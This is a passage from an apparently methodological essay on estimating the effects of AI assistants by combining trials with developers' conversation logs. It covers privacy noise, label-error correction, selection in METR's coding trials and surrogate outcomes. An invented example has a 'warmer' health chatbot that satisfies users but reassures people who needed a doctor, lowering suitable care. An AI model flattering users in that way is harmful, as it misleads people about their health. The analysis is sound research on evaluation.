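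*Combining Observational and Experimental Data for Causal Inference Considering Data Privacy* (Mann, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2024) simulates a problem very close to an outside evaluator's, with a trial of about 100 people and noisy averages from 10,000 people in the target population. The average effect was 0.86 among the trial participants and 0.5 in the population. The 95 percent intervals from the trial alone contained 0.5 in only 51 percent of simulations. Reweighting the trial to match 11 noisy averages with an epsilon of 1 raised this to 94 percent. With 21 averages and the same epsilon, the noise was so large that in many simulations no set of weights could match them.

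That failure was partly avoidable. Mann and colleagues divided epsilon over a larger table that also covered every pair of variables, so the averages, which were all the weighting needed, received only about a twelfth of it. A developer that knew what the evaluator wanted could have published only the averages, with far less noise. However, the stated epsilons are too low. The researchers gave each average the full budget for averages, as if each column of the table described different people. Each person contributes to every column, so these epsilons should be added together, which makes the total roughly four times the stated one.

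Counts are also much easier to protect than an estimated effect. Guha and Reiter can guarantee only that one record changes an estimated difference in success rates by at most 2, or 200 percentage points. They reduce this limit by splitting the data into 100 groups and averaging the groups' estimates. Even so, if half of a total epsilon of 1 is used for the effect, their formula gives noise with a scale of 4 percentage points. The errors they report from simulations with 10,000 people are smaller, at 1 to 2 points.

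Noise can produce absurd results when a dataset is small and has many variables. Webb and colleagues protected data from a trial of 947 high-risk youths in Monrovia, Liberia, some of whom had received therapy, a $200 cash grant, or both. In the original data, with seven background characteristics in the regression, therapy and cash together lowered an index of antisocial behaviour by 0.25 standard deviations, and cash alone had no significant effect. They then generated artificial participants from a noisy table of variable combinations, with an epsilon of 1. In these data, the combined treatment lowered the index by only 0.04 standard deviations, and cash alone significantly raised it by 0.34.

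Another of their methods, which also adds noise to the regression's coefficients, estimated that therapy alone lowered the index by 37 standard deviations, compared with the original figure of 0.07. The method had to divide an epsilon of 1 among the background characteristics and eight outcomes, leaving about 0.006 for each treatment effect. Even with a total epsilon of 9, it estimated that cash changed the probability of carrying a weapon by −46, although a probability cannot change by more than 1.

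Webb and colleagues conclude that fairly simple methods allow valid inference from protected data. Their simulations with 1,000 people support this better than the Liberian trial does. They acknowledge that the methods do not quite meet the definition of differential privacy, because they used the observed range of each variable and only the combinations that occurred in the data, without protecting either. For an evaluator, the trial's small size of 947 people is more relevant. The four-cell table has more than 250 times as many records and only four numbers to protect.

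### Hidden cells

Suppose the developer withholds the count for novices with unfamiliar tasks, and the evaluator rescales the other three shares to add up to 1. The estimate becomes

(0.5 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 − 0.2 × 10) / 0.9 = 11.1 points.

It barely moves because the effect in the hidden cell, +10, is close to the average in the others. In general, if a share h of use is hidden, the error is

h × (average effect in the visible cells − average effect in the hidden cells),

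which can never exceed h times the range of possible effects. If the hidden effect could be anywhere between −10 and +20, the lowest and highest in the table, the bound is 0.1 × 30 = 3 points, and the true overall effect must lie between +9 and +12. If the hidden effect could be anything from −100 to +100, the overall effect could be anywhere from 0 to +20.

If the developer publishes the total number of conversations, the evaluator doesn't need to rescale. The evaluator can then work out that the visible cells account for 90 percent of use and the hidden cell holds the other 10 percent. The trial measured an effect of +10 in the hidden cell, so adding 0.1 × 10 to the visible cells' contribution of 10 gives exactly +11.

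A real minimum-size rule would remove small cells, not one with 25,000 conversations. It might remove 300 cells with 50 conversations each, which together make up 6 percent of the sample. The evaluator would know their combined share but not how it was divided among them. If the trial found effects between −10 and +20 points in those cells, the overall effect would be uncertain within a range of at most 1.8 points.

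Suppression is therefore a minor problem for an average over all use, but it can ruin a study of harm. If the assistant lowers success by 60 points in a hidden 1 percent of tasks, leaving those tasks out raises the average by only about 0.7 points, but an evaluator could not tell how many people do such tasks.

### Totals without the joint table

If the developer publishes only that novices do 60 percent of the tasks and that 70 percent of the tasks are routine, many different joint tables fit. Let x be the share of tasks that are both routine and done by novices. The two totals fix everything else:

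- novices with unfamiliar tasks: 0.6 − x
- experts with routine tasks: 0.7 − x
- experts with unfamiliar tasks: x − 0.3

None of these shares can be negative, so x must lie between 0.3 and 0.6. The average effect is

20x + 10(0.6 − x) + 10(0.7 − x) − 10(x − 0.3) = 16 − 10x,

which falls from +13 points when x is 0.3 to +10 when x is 0.6. The true value of x is 0.5, which gives +11. Every effect from +10 to +13 is compatible with the published totals, and a larger sample of conversations would not narrow the range.

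Entropy balancing returns +11.8 because it preserves the trial's association between experience and type of task. That association was zero, since novices and experts each split their tasks evenly. The method therefore sets x to 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and 16 − 4.2 = 11.8. The two totals don't support this value of x over any other, so an interval around +11.8 that covers only sampling error leaves out the uncertainty about x.

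The width of the range depends on the size of the *interaction* and on how evenly the totals are split. The interaction is how much the gap between the assistant's effects on routine and unfamiliar tasks differs between novices and experts. Here it is (20 − 10) − (10 − (−10)) = −10 points, the number that multiplies x. If it were zero, the totals would be enough. If the assistant lowered experts' success on unfamiliar tasks by 40 points instead of 10, the interaction would be −40 points and the range would be 12 points wide. If instead 95 percent of the tasks in the original example came from novices, x would have to lie between 0.65 and 0.7, and the range would be half a point wide.

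Since the trial measures the interaction, an evaluator can work out in advance whether a joint table is worth requesting. Artificial rows from the developer may not solve the problem. Webb and colleagues point out that data generated from a model always appear to fit that model, even when the original data do not. If a developer generated rows on the assumption that experience and task type are unrelated, the evaluator would find x = 0.42 in them and could not tell that this value came from an assumption.

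Sometimes the trial is the side with the missing information, because the developer reports a characteristic that the evaluator never recorded. Yamin, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for Missing Covariates in Heterogeneous Treatment Estimation*, apply the same reasoning to this case. They borrow it from *ecological inference*, which political scientists use to estimate how different groups voted from the totals in each district. If a subgroup makes up a share ν of a larger group, and no effect can exceed R in either direction, the effect in the subgroup must lie between

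(group effect − R(1 − ν)) / ν and (group effect + R(1 − ν)) / ν,

or between −R and R where those limits are tighter. Suppose the coding trial had recorded only the type of task. It would have found an average effect of 12 points on routine tasks. Novices do five sevenths of the routine tasks in deployment, and with R = 100 points the formula puts the effect on them between −23 and +57.

That interval contains the true effect of +20, but the evaluator could not justify using it, because Yamin and colleagues assume that the subgroup makes up the same share of the larger group in both populations, and novices did only a fifth of the routine tasks in the trial. With ν = 0.2, the formula gives an interval from −100 to +100. If the assumption held, the average effect on routine tasks would carry over to deployment and no bounds would be needed. The method is most useful for deciding whether a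 particular subgroup should get the treatment.

### Wrong labels

A developer that infers experience from conversations will get some users wrong. Suppose its model correctly labels 80 percent of novices and 90 percent of experts, whatever the task. The labelled share of novices with routine tasks is then

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.42,

because the model misses a fifth of the real novices and adds a tenth of the experts. The same calculation gives 10 percent for novices with unfamiliar tasks, 28 percent for experts with routine tasks and 20 percent for experts with unfamiliar ones. The estimated effect is

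0.42 × 20 + 0.10 × 10 + 0.28 × 10 − 0.20 × 10 = 10.2 points.

If the evaluator knows the error rates, it can undo this. Among the 70 percent of tasks that are routine, the labelled novices consist of 0.8 times the real novices plus 0.1 times everyone else. Solving 0.42 = 0.8x + 0.1(0.7 − x) gives x = 0.35/0.7 = 0.5, the true share. The same step for unfamiliar tasks gives 0.1, and the estimate returns to +11. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this correction for language models that grade other models' answers. It dates from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests, and its general form is

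true share = (labelled share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

where *sensitivity* is the chance that the model recognizes a novice and *specificity* the chance that it recognizes an expert.

The correction works only if these rates hold in deployment, and an evaluator can usually measure them only on its own participants. Suppose real users say more about themselves than participants do, so the model recognizes 95 percent of the novices among them. The uncorrected estimate is then 11.25 points, close to the truth. If the evaluator corrects it using the 80 percent measured in the trial, the estimate moves away from the truth, to 12.5 points. In this example, each percentage point of error in the assumed sensitivity moves the corrected estimate by about a tenth of a point.

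The estimate also depends on which error rates the evaluator carries over. In the trial, where 20 percent of the programmers are novices, only two thirds of those labelled "novice" really are. In deployment, where novices do 60 percent of the tasks, the figure is 92 percent with the same model. An evaluator who applied the trial's two thirds to the deployment labels, along with the matching figure for those labelled "expert", would conclude that novices do 37 percent of the tasks. Another common method, which adjusts the share of deployment tasks labelled "novice" by the trial's average labelling error, would give 48 percent.

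Lee and colleagues show that when the mix of people changes, the chance that someone labeled "novice" is a novice changes too, even if the chance that a novice gets that label stays the same. In their simulations, they kept the share of correct answers at 50 percent in the data of interest and varied it from 25 to 75 percent in the human-checked sample. Only the 1978 correction remained unbiased. But they built constant sensitivity and specificity into the simulations, so the result doesn't show that real models have them.

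The error rates are estimated from a limited number of people, which adds uncertainty. Only participants who worked with the assistant have conversations to label, so the check can use about 100 novices and 400 experts from the coding trial. This source alone would give the corrected estimate a standard error of about 0.4 points, half the 0.8-point error that the correction removes. Under a rule derived by Lee and colleagues, about 60 percent of the people in the check should be novices. The correction becomes useless as the sum of sensitivity and specificity approaches 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

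The method has worked on real data, though not very precisely. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to predict how users of the website Chatbot Arena had voted between pairs of chatbot answers. They estimated the model's error rates from a tenth of the votes and tested the correction for six chatbots on the rest. The correction removed nearly all the bias in the estimated win rates, and the 95 percent intervals contained the true rate in 95 to 99 percent of trials, but those intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

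On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven models they tested was accurate enough to improve on using the human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The same arithmetic applies to the coding example. If the developer asked 500 randomly chosen users about their experience and used the answers to correct the labels on all 250,000 conversations, the estimated share of novices would have a standard error of 2.3 points. Counting the novices among those 500 users would give a standard error of 2.2 points. The survey alone would be just as precise and would need no assumption about error rates, provided that the users who answered resembled those who didn't.

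### Which damage matters most?

In a trial with 1,000 participants, none of these errors comes close to the sampling error of about 10 points either way. They can exceed it when the trial is larger or the effects differ more sharply between groups. For instance, with an interaction of −40 points, the range caused by missing joint shares extends further than the sampling error on one side.

Noise is a minor problem when the developer has many conversations and publishes few tables. It becomes serious when dozens of statistics are drawn from a few thousand records, or when the privacy guarantee covers people with hundreds of conversations each. Suppressed cells matter mainly to evaluators interested in rare uses.

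This gives developers a reason to publish joint tables with noise instead of withholding them, a common habit that may seem more cautious. In the coding example, withholding the table leaves a range of 3 points, while the noise adds an error of 0.00015 and comes with a formal guarantee. An evaluator who can make only one request should ask for the joint table of the characteristics that interact most strongly in the trial.

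Wrong labels are the hardest error to repair because they affect the joint table too and can't be detected from it. A developer could publish the exact count in every cell and still be wrong about which users are novices. Checking the labels requires information about real users' experience from a source other than their conversations.

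## Do the logs describe the people and tasks the effect is about?

Even with perfect labels, the logs cover only the people who chose to use the model and the tasks they chose to give it. Programming is a good test of how much this matters because METR, a non-profit, has run two randomized trials of AI coding tools, analysed its own staff's coding transcripts, and taken part in Anthropic's 2026 pilot.

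### Two trials of coding tools

In METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers submitted 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), yet the developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools they used are long out of date.

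*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial, which METR began in August 2025 and which included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the 10 developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI changed the time per task by −18 percent (interval −38 to +9 percent). Among the 47 new developers, the change was −4 percent (interval −15 to +9 percent).

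METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too pessimistic about AI. More developers than before declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

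Suppose, for example, that AI saves a developer 5 percent of the time on four tasks out of five, and 90 percent on the fifth. The average saving is 22 percent, but if the developer submits only tasks with the 5 percent saving, the trial finds 5 percent. Random assignment cannot correct this because it happens after the developer has decided what to submit.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of them. This threatens the trial's internal validity, because if people abandoned the hardest tasks, work without AI would look faster than it is. METR thought this problem less serious, and noted that selection seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks.

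### What the transcripts show

Studying transcripts doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In January 2026, seven of METR's technical staff produced 5,305 transcripts with Claude Code. A METR researcher used them to estimate a *time savings factor*, the time the work would have taken without AI divided by the time it took with AI. To measure the time with AI, the researcher counted the 10-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message. For the time without AI, one language model summarized each transcript, and another estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts. The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people.

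The second model's guesses replace a control group. The researcher checked them against 34 staff estimates, which were also guesses. On average the model's guesses were within a factor of two or three of the staff estimates, and they were usually higher.

The researcher calls the time savings factor a "soft upper bound" on the productivity gain, partly because the model overestimates how long the work would take without AI. It tends to count a task as successful if the user leaves without complaining, and it can fail to detect that a session is a second attempt at a task that failed in another session. Its estimates also assume a generic engineer, whereas METR's staff mostly do work they specialize in and would finish it faster. When several staff members estimated their own savings over a few days, every estimate was below the model's.

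The factor also leaves out the rest of the working day. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings is only 2.5 times as productive overall. The factor is only a rough upper bound on the overall gain, because the same person might save even more time on work these transcripts don't include, such as questions to a chatbot.

In a separate survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The table gives all these results as speed factors, where 1 means no change.

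| Evidence | People | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 developers | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 developers | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 developers | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |
| Transcripts, January 2026 | 7 METR staff | 1.5 to 13 |
| Survey, February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | 3 (median answer) |

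The tools improved over this period and the people differed, so selection explains only part of the gap between the trials and the rest.

In the pilot, METR applied a similar method to other people's Claude Code sessions. According to Anthropic, early results suggest that newer models save significantly more time than older ones. METR also compared Claude's estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers, and found that the two were correlated. This is a weak check on the size of the savings, since estimates that were all three times too long would still correlate perfectly with the true times. A constant error like this cancels out when METR compares two models, but only if people give both models similar tasks.

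The logs may not describe the people and tasks the effect is about, since the mix of tasks can change within months. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent of Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, while writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20 percent. METR's full analysis may address this, but at the start of December 2026 Anthropic still listed the write-up as unfinished.

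### People who chose to use AI

The logs contain only people who chose the model, which is appropriate if the evaluator is interested in current users. But it is hard to find trial participants who resemble those users. In METR's survey, people who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains. Practice may have made them better at using AI, or they may use it more because it suits their work.

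Reweighting can help with differences between trial participants and real users that both the trial and the AI developer record. AI developers know how much people use their tools, and Anthropic puts the average for Claude Code at 20 hours a week. An evaluator could ask participants about their hours before the trial and give more weight to those who use AI as much as real users do.

People choose AI partly for reasons that no questionnaire covers. If programmers with awkward old codebases give up on the tool, the trial may include them while the logs do not. Weighting by hours of use would help, because these programmers use the tool little, but it would not capture differences among heavy users.

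### Tasks that people chose to give it

The logs also leave out the work that people do without AI. If the trial includes a kind of task, an evaluator can correct for how often users bring it, but this doesn't account for which tasks of that kind they choose to bring. For example, users may give Claude the bugs they expect it to fix and handle the others themselves, though all of these bugs would count as "fixing code".

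Researchers can record this choice by asking participants, before random assignment, whether they would normally use AI for each task. Only the tasks with a "yes" are comparable to those in the logs. This works only if participants submit those tasks, and developers in METR's second trial tended to hold them back.

Some tasks in the logs exist only because of AI, which is a harder problem. Anthropic found that 8.6 percent of its staff's Claude Code tasks were small fixes that would normally have been low priority. In METR's transcript study, one staff member judged that 3.5 of 8 completed pieces of work would not have happened without AI. Those 3.5 accounted for about 47 percent of the estimated time that all 8 would have taken without AI. Such tasks would otherwise have been left undone, so the hours "saved" overstate what the person gained.

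Suppose a developer's core work takes 40 hours a week by hand and 32 hours with AI. The developer spends the 8 hours saved building dashboards that would have taken 80 hours by hand. The logs show 120 hours' worth of work done in 40 hours, a speedup of 3 times, but the speedup on the work the developer would have done anyway is 1.25 times.

The gain in value is somewhere between the two. The dashboards must be worth less than 80 hours of core work by hand, or the developer would have built them before. They must also be worth at least 10 hours of core work by hand, because the developer could have done that much with AI in those 8 hours. The week's work is therefore worth between 50 and 120 hours of the old core work, or 1.25 to 3 times as much as before.

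This reasoning assumes that extra core work is as valuable as the rest and that people spend their time sensibly. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thinks people may not spend it sensibly, partly because writing code with AI is often more fun than it used to be. If the developer built the dashboards for fun, the gain could be below 1.25.

Respondents to METR's survey said AI multiplied their speed by a median factor of 3, but the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. These answers are self-reports from a convenience sample, and only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied. Still, an evaluator who weights a trial by the tasks in the logs estimates the speed gain on tasks people do with AI, which is a poor guide to how much more they accomplish.

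### Sessions and people

METR's 5,305 transcripts come from seven people, about 760 each, so they can show differences among only those seven. More transcripts from the same staff would make the estimate of each person's factor more precise but wouldn't show what an eighth person's factor would be.

Averages over sessions and averages over people can also differ widely. Suppose one person has 91 sessions and saves 60 percent of the task time in each, while nine others have one session each and save 10 percent. The average saving is 55.5 percent per session but 15 percent per person. The first figure is relevant to the total amount of work, and the second to the typical user. An evaluator who recruits a representative sample of users and then weights it by shares of sessions mixes the two averages.

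A developer can easily solve this problem before releasing anything, by dividing each session's weight by the number of sessions its user had. Outsiders cannot do this from a table of session counts. Anthropic's coding study averages 1.7 sessions per person, but that average doesn't show how unevenly the sessions are spread. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 scientists who had enrolled in a plan for academic researchers, so it could report how the *average scientist* divides their messages between activities.

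Sessions don't match tasks one to one either. One task may take several sessions, especially if the first attempt fails, and a person may run several sessions at once. Suppose two sessions run during the same hour, and each produces work that would have taken two hours by hand. Measuring each session separately gives a factor of 2, but the person has done four hours' work in one hour, a factor of 4. METR's researcher avoided this error by adding up each person's work for the day and counting overlapping time once. The staff member with the highest time savings ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. METR's trials assigned tasks one at a time, so they may understate what people gain from running several sessions at once.

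Reweighting alone cannot turn session counts into task counts. Someone has to link the sessions that belong to the same task, and only the developer has the records to do that.

### Traits that the model helps to create

A developer that infers users' experience from their conversations relies on text that the model helped to write. In Anthropic's coding study, Claude rates each user's expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they give directions, what they ask Claude to verify, and whether they tend to correct Claude or Claude tends to correct them.

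The last of these depends on Claude as well as the user, because a better model makes fewer mistakes for an expert to correct. Suppose half the users are experts. With an old model, the classifier recognizes 90 percent of the experts and mislabels 10 percent of the novices as experts, so it reports that half the users are experts. With a new model, it recognizes only 70 percent of the experts, and the reported share falls to 40 percent, although the users haven't changed. The classifier's error rates from a trial of the old model would not correct its labels for the new one.

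Anthropic found that novices reached "verified success" in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success means a model judged the session successful and found firm evidence, such as passing tests. Some of this gap may be circular. If Claude leads a user astray and later has to correct their confusion, the session fails and the user looks like a novice. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, but this does not remove the circularity.

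Experimental evidence indicates that AI changes what an observer would infer about a task from the finished work. Kwa reports that in METR's first trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code to completed tasks when AI was allowed. The estimate is based on only 10 developers and old models, but it means that an evaluator who judged a task's size by the amount of code would overestimate the size of tasks done with AI.

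Reweighting by such a trait is a problem in the trial because the control arm has no conversations to rate. If the evaluator weights only the AI arm, the two arms no longer contain the same mix of people, and the comparison loses the benefit of random assignment.

An evaluator therefore needs a trait that exists before the model is involved, which a survey of users could supply. Inferring the trait from only a user's first message would exclude the model's replies in that session, but not its influence from earlier sessions, when it may have taught the user the vocabulary or written the project files. Anthropic's occupation classifier relies partly on such files and vocabulary, and had enough evidence to assign an occupation in only about 70 percent of sessions.

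### When the trial and the logs lose opposite groups

Some of the potential participants keenest on AI stayed out of METR's second trial because they refused to work without it. Such people probably account for much of the usage in the logs. The trial and the logs can therefore have little overlap, especially where the effect of AI may be largest.

Suppose a third of programmers are keen users, who save 50 percent of their time with AI, a third are occasional users, who save 20 percent, and a third are reluctant users, who save nothing. The keen users refuse to join a trial, which recruits equal numbers of the other two groups and finds an average saving of 10 percent. In the logs, keen users do 80 percent of the tasks and occasional users do the rest, so the average saving in deployment is 44 percent.

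If the evaluator has recorded how keen people are, it can drop the reluctant users and estimate a saving of 20 percent for occasional users. But no weights can represent the 80 percent of use that comes from other people. The situation is worse if the evaluator has recorded only programming experience and the three groups are equally experienced. Every weight is then 1, so the effective sample size is the full sample and the estimate stays at 10 percent, with no sign that anything is wrong.

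The evaluator can still set a lower bound of 20 percent on the saving in deployment by assuming that keen users gain at least as much as occasional ones. METR similarly calls its estimates a likely lower bound, because the missing people and tasks are those with the highest *expected* gains.

Expected gains may not match real ones. In the first trial, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The argument still holds if people overestimate every saving by the same amount, because they will still hold back the tasks on which AI helps most. The lower bound depends on whether people can correctly rank their tasks and themselves by how much AI helps. An evaluator can partly check this by asking people to predict the saving on each submitted task before random assignment, then testing whether the effect is larger where the prediction was higher. This check does not cover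 tasks that people never submit.

METR has suggested higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments to keep keen AI users in its trials. It has also considered assigning each person to use AI for all their tasks or for none. That would reduce selection bias in the tasks but deter more people from taking part, since half the participants would have to give up AI completely.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) takes another approach. Every participant had eight hours of working time to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants could not hold back tasks, and all of them worked with AI, so keen users had less reason to refuse to take part.

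However, a trial with one task cannot be reweighted to match the variety of tasks in the logs. The factor of 1.8 also compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6. To find out how much Fable 5 helps compared with no AI, an evaluator would need to know how much Opus 4.6 helps, and measuring that requires some people to work without AI.

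## Can signals in conversations stand in for outcomes?

A developer can count how many users thank the model, complain or mention that they feel lonely, but its logs seldom show whether a user's health improved or whether their code still worked a month later. An evaluator may therefore want a *surrogate outcome*, an easily observed signal that stands in for the outcome itself. METR's model-judged completion times are one example. Medicine has used surrogates for decades. Cancer trials, for instance, often measure whether tumours shrink because measuring survival takes years.

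### The condition a surrogate must meet

A surrogate is valid if, once we know it and the person's traits, neither the treatment nor the population tells us anything more about the outcome. Write C for the signal in the conversation, Z for the traits, X for the assigned version of the model, and S for the selection node that distinguishes trial participants from real users. The condition has two parts:

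(Y ⊥ X | C, Z) and (Y ⊥ S | C, Z)

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first part, *surrogacy*, in 1989. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets it out together with the second part, *comparability*, and shows how the two allow researchers to fill in missing outcomes. In the notation of the earlier transport formulas, the result is

P∗(y | do(x)) = Σ_{c,z} P(y | c, z) · P∗(c | do(x), z) · P∗(z)

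The first factor comes from a trial that recorded both signals and outcomes. Since this factor doesn't contain x, an evaluator could estimate it in a trial of last year's model and use the estimate for this year's. The developer would only have to report how often the new version produces each signal among each kind of user. Without surrogacy, the evaluator would have to collect outcomes again for every new version.

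The formula can compare two versions of a model or give the average outcome with a model. The average outcome without the model still has to come from a trial's control arm, because that arm has no conversations to label.

### How a good signal can give the wrong sign

A signal that correlates strongly with the outcome may still be a poor substitute for it. In an invented case, a developer gives a warmer version of a health chatbot to a random half of its users. The signal is whether the user sounds satisfied at the end of the conversation, and the outcome is whether they get suitable care.

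| | Old version | Warmer version |
|---|---|---|
| Users who sound satisfied | 50% | 70% |
| Satisfied users who get suitable care | 80% | 60% |
| Other users who get suitable care | 40% | 40% |
| **All users who get suitable care** | **60%** | **54%** |

Satisfied users are more likely than the others to get suitable care with both versions. With the old version, 80 percent of satisfied users and 40 percent of the others get it. The warmer version satisfies 70 percent of users, so an evaluator who knew only the outcomes for the old version would predict that 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68 percent of all users get suitable care with the warmer one, a gain of 8 points. The share actually falls by 6 points, because the warmer version also reassures people who should have seen a doctor. Surrogacy fails because satisfied users' outcomes differ between the two versions.

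Statisticians call this reversal the *surrogate paradox*, and it can occur even if the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) repeats a numerical example about drugs that suppress an irregular heartbeat. Suppression hardly matters for 70 percent of patients, of whom 99 percent do well with it and 98 percent without it. The other 30 percent depend on it, and 98 percent of them do well with it and none without it. The drug raises the rate of suppression from 2 to 99 percent in the first group but lowers it from 98 to 79 percent in the second. Overall, suppression rises from 31 to 93 percent of patients, but the share who do well falls from 97 to 93 percent. Nobody has recorded which group each patient belongs to, so the data on suppression look excellent.

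Real drugs have failed in this way. One suppressed irregular heartbeats but caused more than 50,000 deaths, according to an estimate that Yin and colleagues cite.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Outcomes must improve as the surrogate rises, the treatment must not lower the surrogate, and people with the same value of the surrogate must do at least as well with the treatment as without it. The last condition fails in both examples. In one, among patients whose irregular heartbeat persists, 97 percent do well without the drug and 10 percent do well with it. Detecting this failure requires outcomes from both arms, which the surrogate was meant to replace.

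Yin and colleagues found a test that needs outcomes only from the control arm, provided that the treatment works entirely through the surrogate and researchers know the size of the surrogate's effect on the outcome. To rule out harm, that effect must exceed a threshold that depends on the data, not just be positive. In the heart example, the threshold is 37 percentage points and the effect of suppression is 30, so the test correctly does not rule out harm. Chatbot evaluators would have trouble using the test because warmth and accuracy affect people in ways that no single label captures.

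Machine labels can also mislead when the classifier makes more errors in one arm of the trial than in the other. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) proves that errors equally common in both arms only rescale the effect, while errors that differ between the arms can reverse it. Suppose a new model reduces emotional dependence from 20 to 15 percent of users. The classifier catches 80 percent of the real cases with either model, but its false alarms rise from 5 to 15 percent of the users who are not dependent, because the new model's friendlier style draws friendlier replies. The labelled rate then rises from 20 to about 25 percent.

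### OpenAI's logs beside a trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab made the fullest attempt to study conversations and outcomes together. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports automated labels for over 3 million conversations, 4,076 survey responses, and a 28-day trial that 981 people completed. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial in more detail.

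A language model answered up to 25 questions about each conversation in the logs, and no human read the conversations. Five questions covered broad themes such as loneliness and dependence. The others asked about specific signs, such as whether the user sought emotional support or the chatbot used a pet name. The conversations came from two groups who used ChatGPT's advanced voice mode: a random sample of its users, and "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Every sign appeared more often in power users' conversations. But among about 6,000 of them, a given sign appeared in almost none of most users' conversations and in more than half of the conversations of a few.

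Phang and colleagues could compare labels with survey answers for only about 400 users. Those who said they considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with the emotional labels. This is encouraging, but they report only the average rate of each label for each survey answer. Without a correlation or error rate, readers cannot tell how often the labels would miss a lonely user. The survey also asked for opinions of ChatGPT and did not measure well-being.

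The trial measured well-being with established questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Participants talked to it for at least five minutes a day. The researchers then ran the same classifiers on the 31,857 conversations. Participants who were lonelier at the start showed more emotional signs, but those who were more dependent on the chatbot did not. The labels therefore seem to indicate loneliness better than dependence.

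On average, participants ended the four weeks less lonely but also less sociable. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so these changes may have come from the season. Heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent, but they chose how much to use the chatbot, and people with less social contact at the start tended to use it more.

Several comparisons between the randomized groups show how treating labels as outcomes could mislead a developer. People assigned personal topics showed more emotional signs than those with a free choice, and ended up slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Treating those signs as a warning would have correctly predicted the difference in loneliness but not the one in dependence. In the text group, 47 percent of the chatbot's messages were empathetic, compared with 43 percent for the engaging voice and 29 percent for the neutral voice.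 A developer that counted empathy as a benefit would have ranked text first, but text users ended up lonelier and more dependent than users of either voice.

These differences are small. For personal topics, the regression coefficients are −0.06 for dependence, scored from 1 to 5, and 0.03 for loneliness, scored from 1 to 4. The regressions also control for time spent with the chatbot, which the assignment affected (text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day and engaging-voice users 6.2). Adjusting for something the treatment changes can reintroduce differences between groups that random assignment removed. Only 39 percent of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study.

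In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 real conversations from the usage logs, most emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. When the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, the researchers found no clear evidence that voice produced more of these signs. They suggest that people who want an emotional exchange choose voice, which someone with only the logs could easily have mistaken for an effect of voice.

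Phang and colleagues presented the two parts side by side and did not reweight any trial effect to match the platform's users. Reweighting would have been hard because OpenAI did not know its users' gender or previous experience with AI. Nearly 70 percent of the trial participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, whereas everyone in the labelled platform groups had. The heaviest user in the trial averaged 28 minutes a day, and the platform's power users may well have spent far longer, so overlap was doubtful among the heaviest users, who were the greatest concern. The labels also differed slightly, since the classifier judged whole conversations on the platform but single messages in the trial. A long conversation is more likely to contain at least one message that the classifier flags wrongly.

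### Good answers and poor outcomes

In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, the most obvious signal in the conversations suggests that the models helped, but participants who used one named a relevant condition less often than the control group did. The reported odds imply that the control group's rate was at most about 48 percent. The trial tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ on ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain.

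Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, traced where the models' 95 percent accuracy on the written scenarios went:

| What the researchers scored | Correct |
|---|---|
| Model's answer to the doctors' full scenario | 95% |
| Model's answer to one message in a participant's own words | 83% |
| Model's answer in a real back-and-forth conversation | 64% |
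| Participant's own final answer | 34% |

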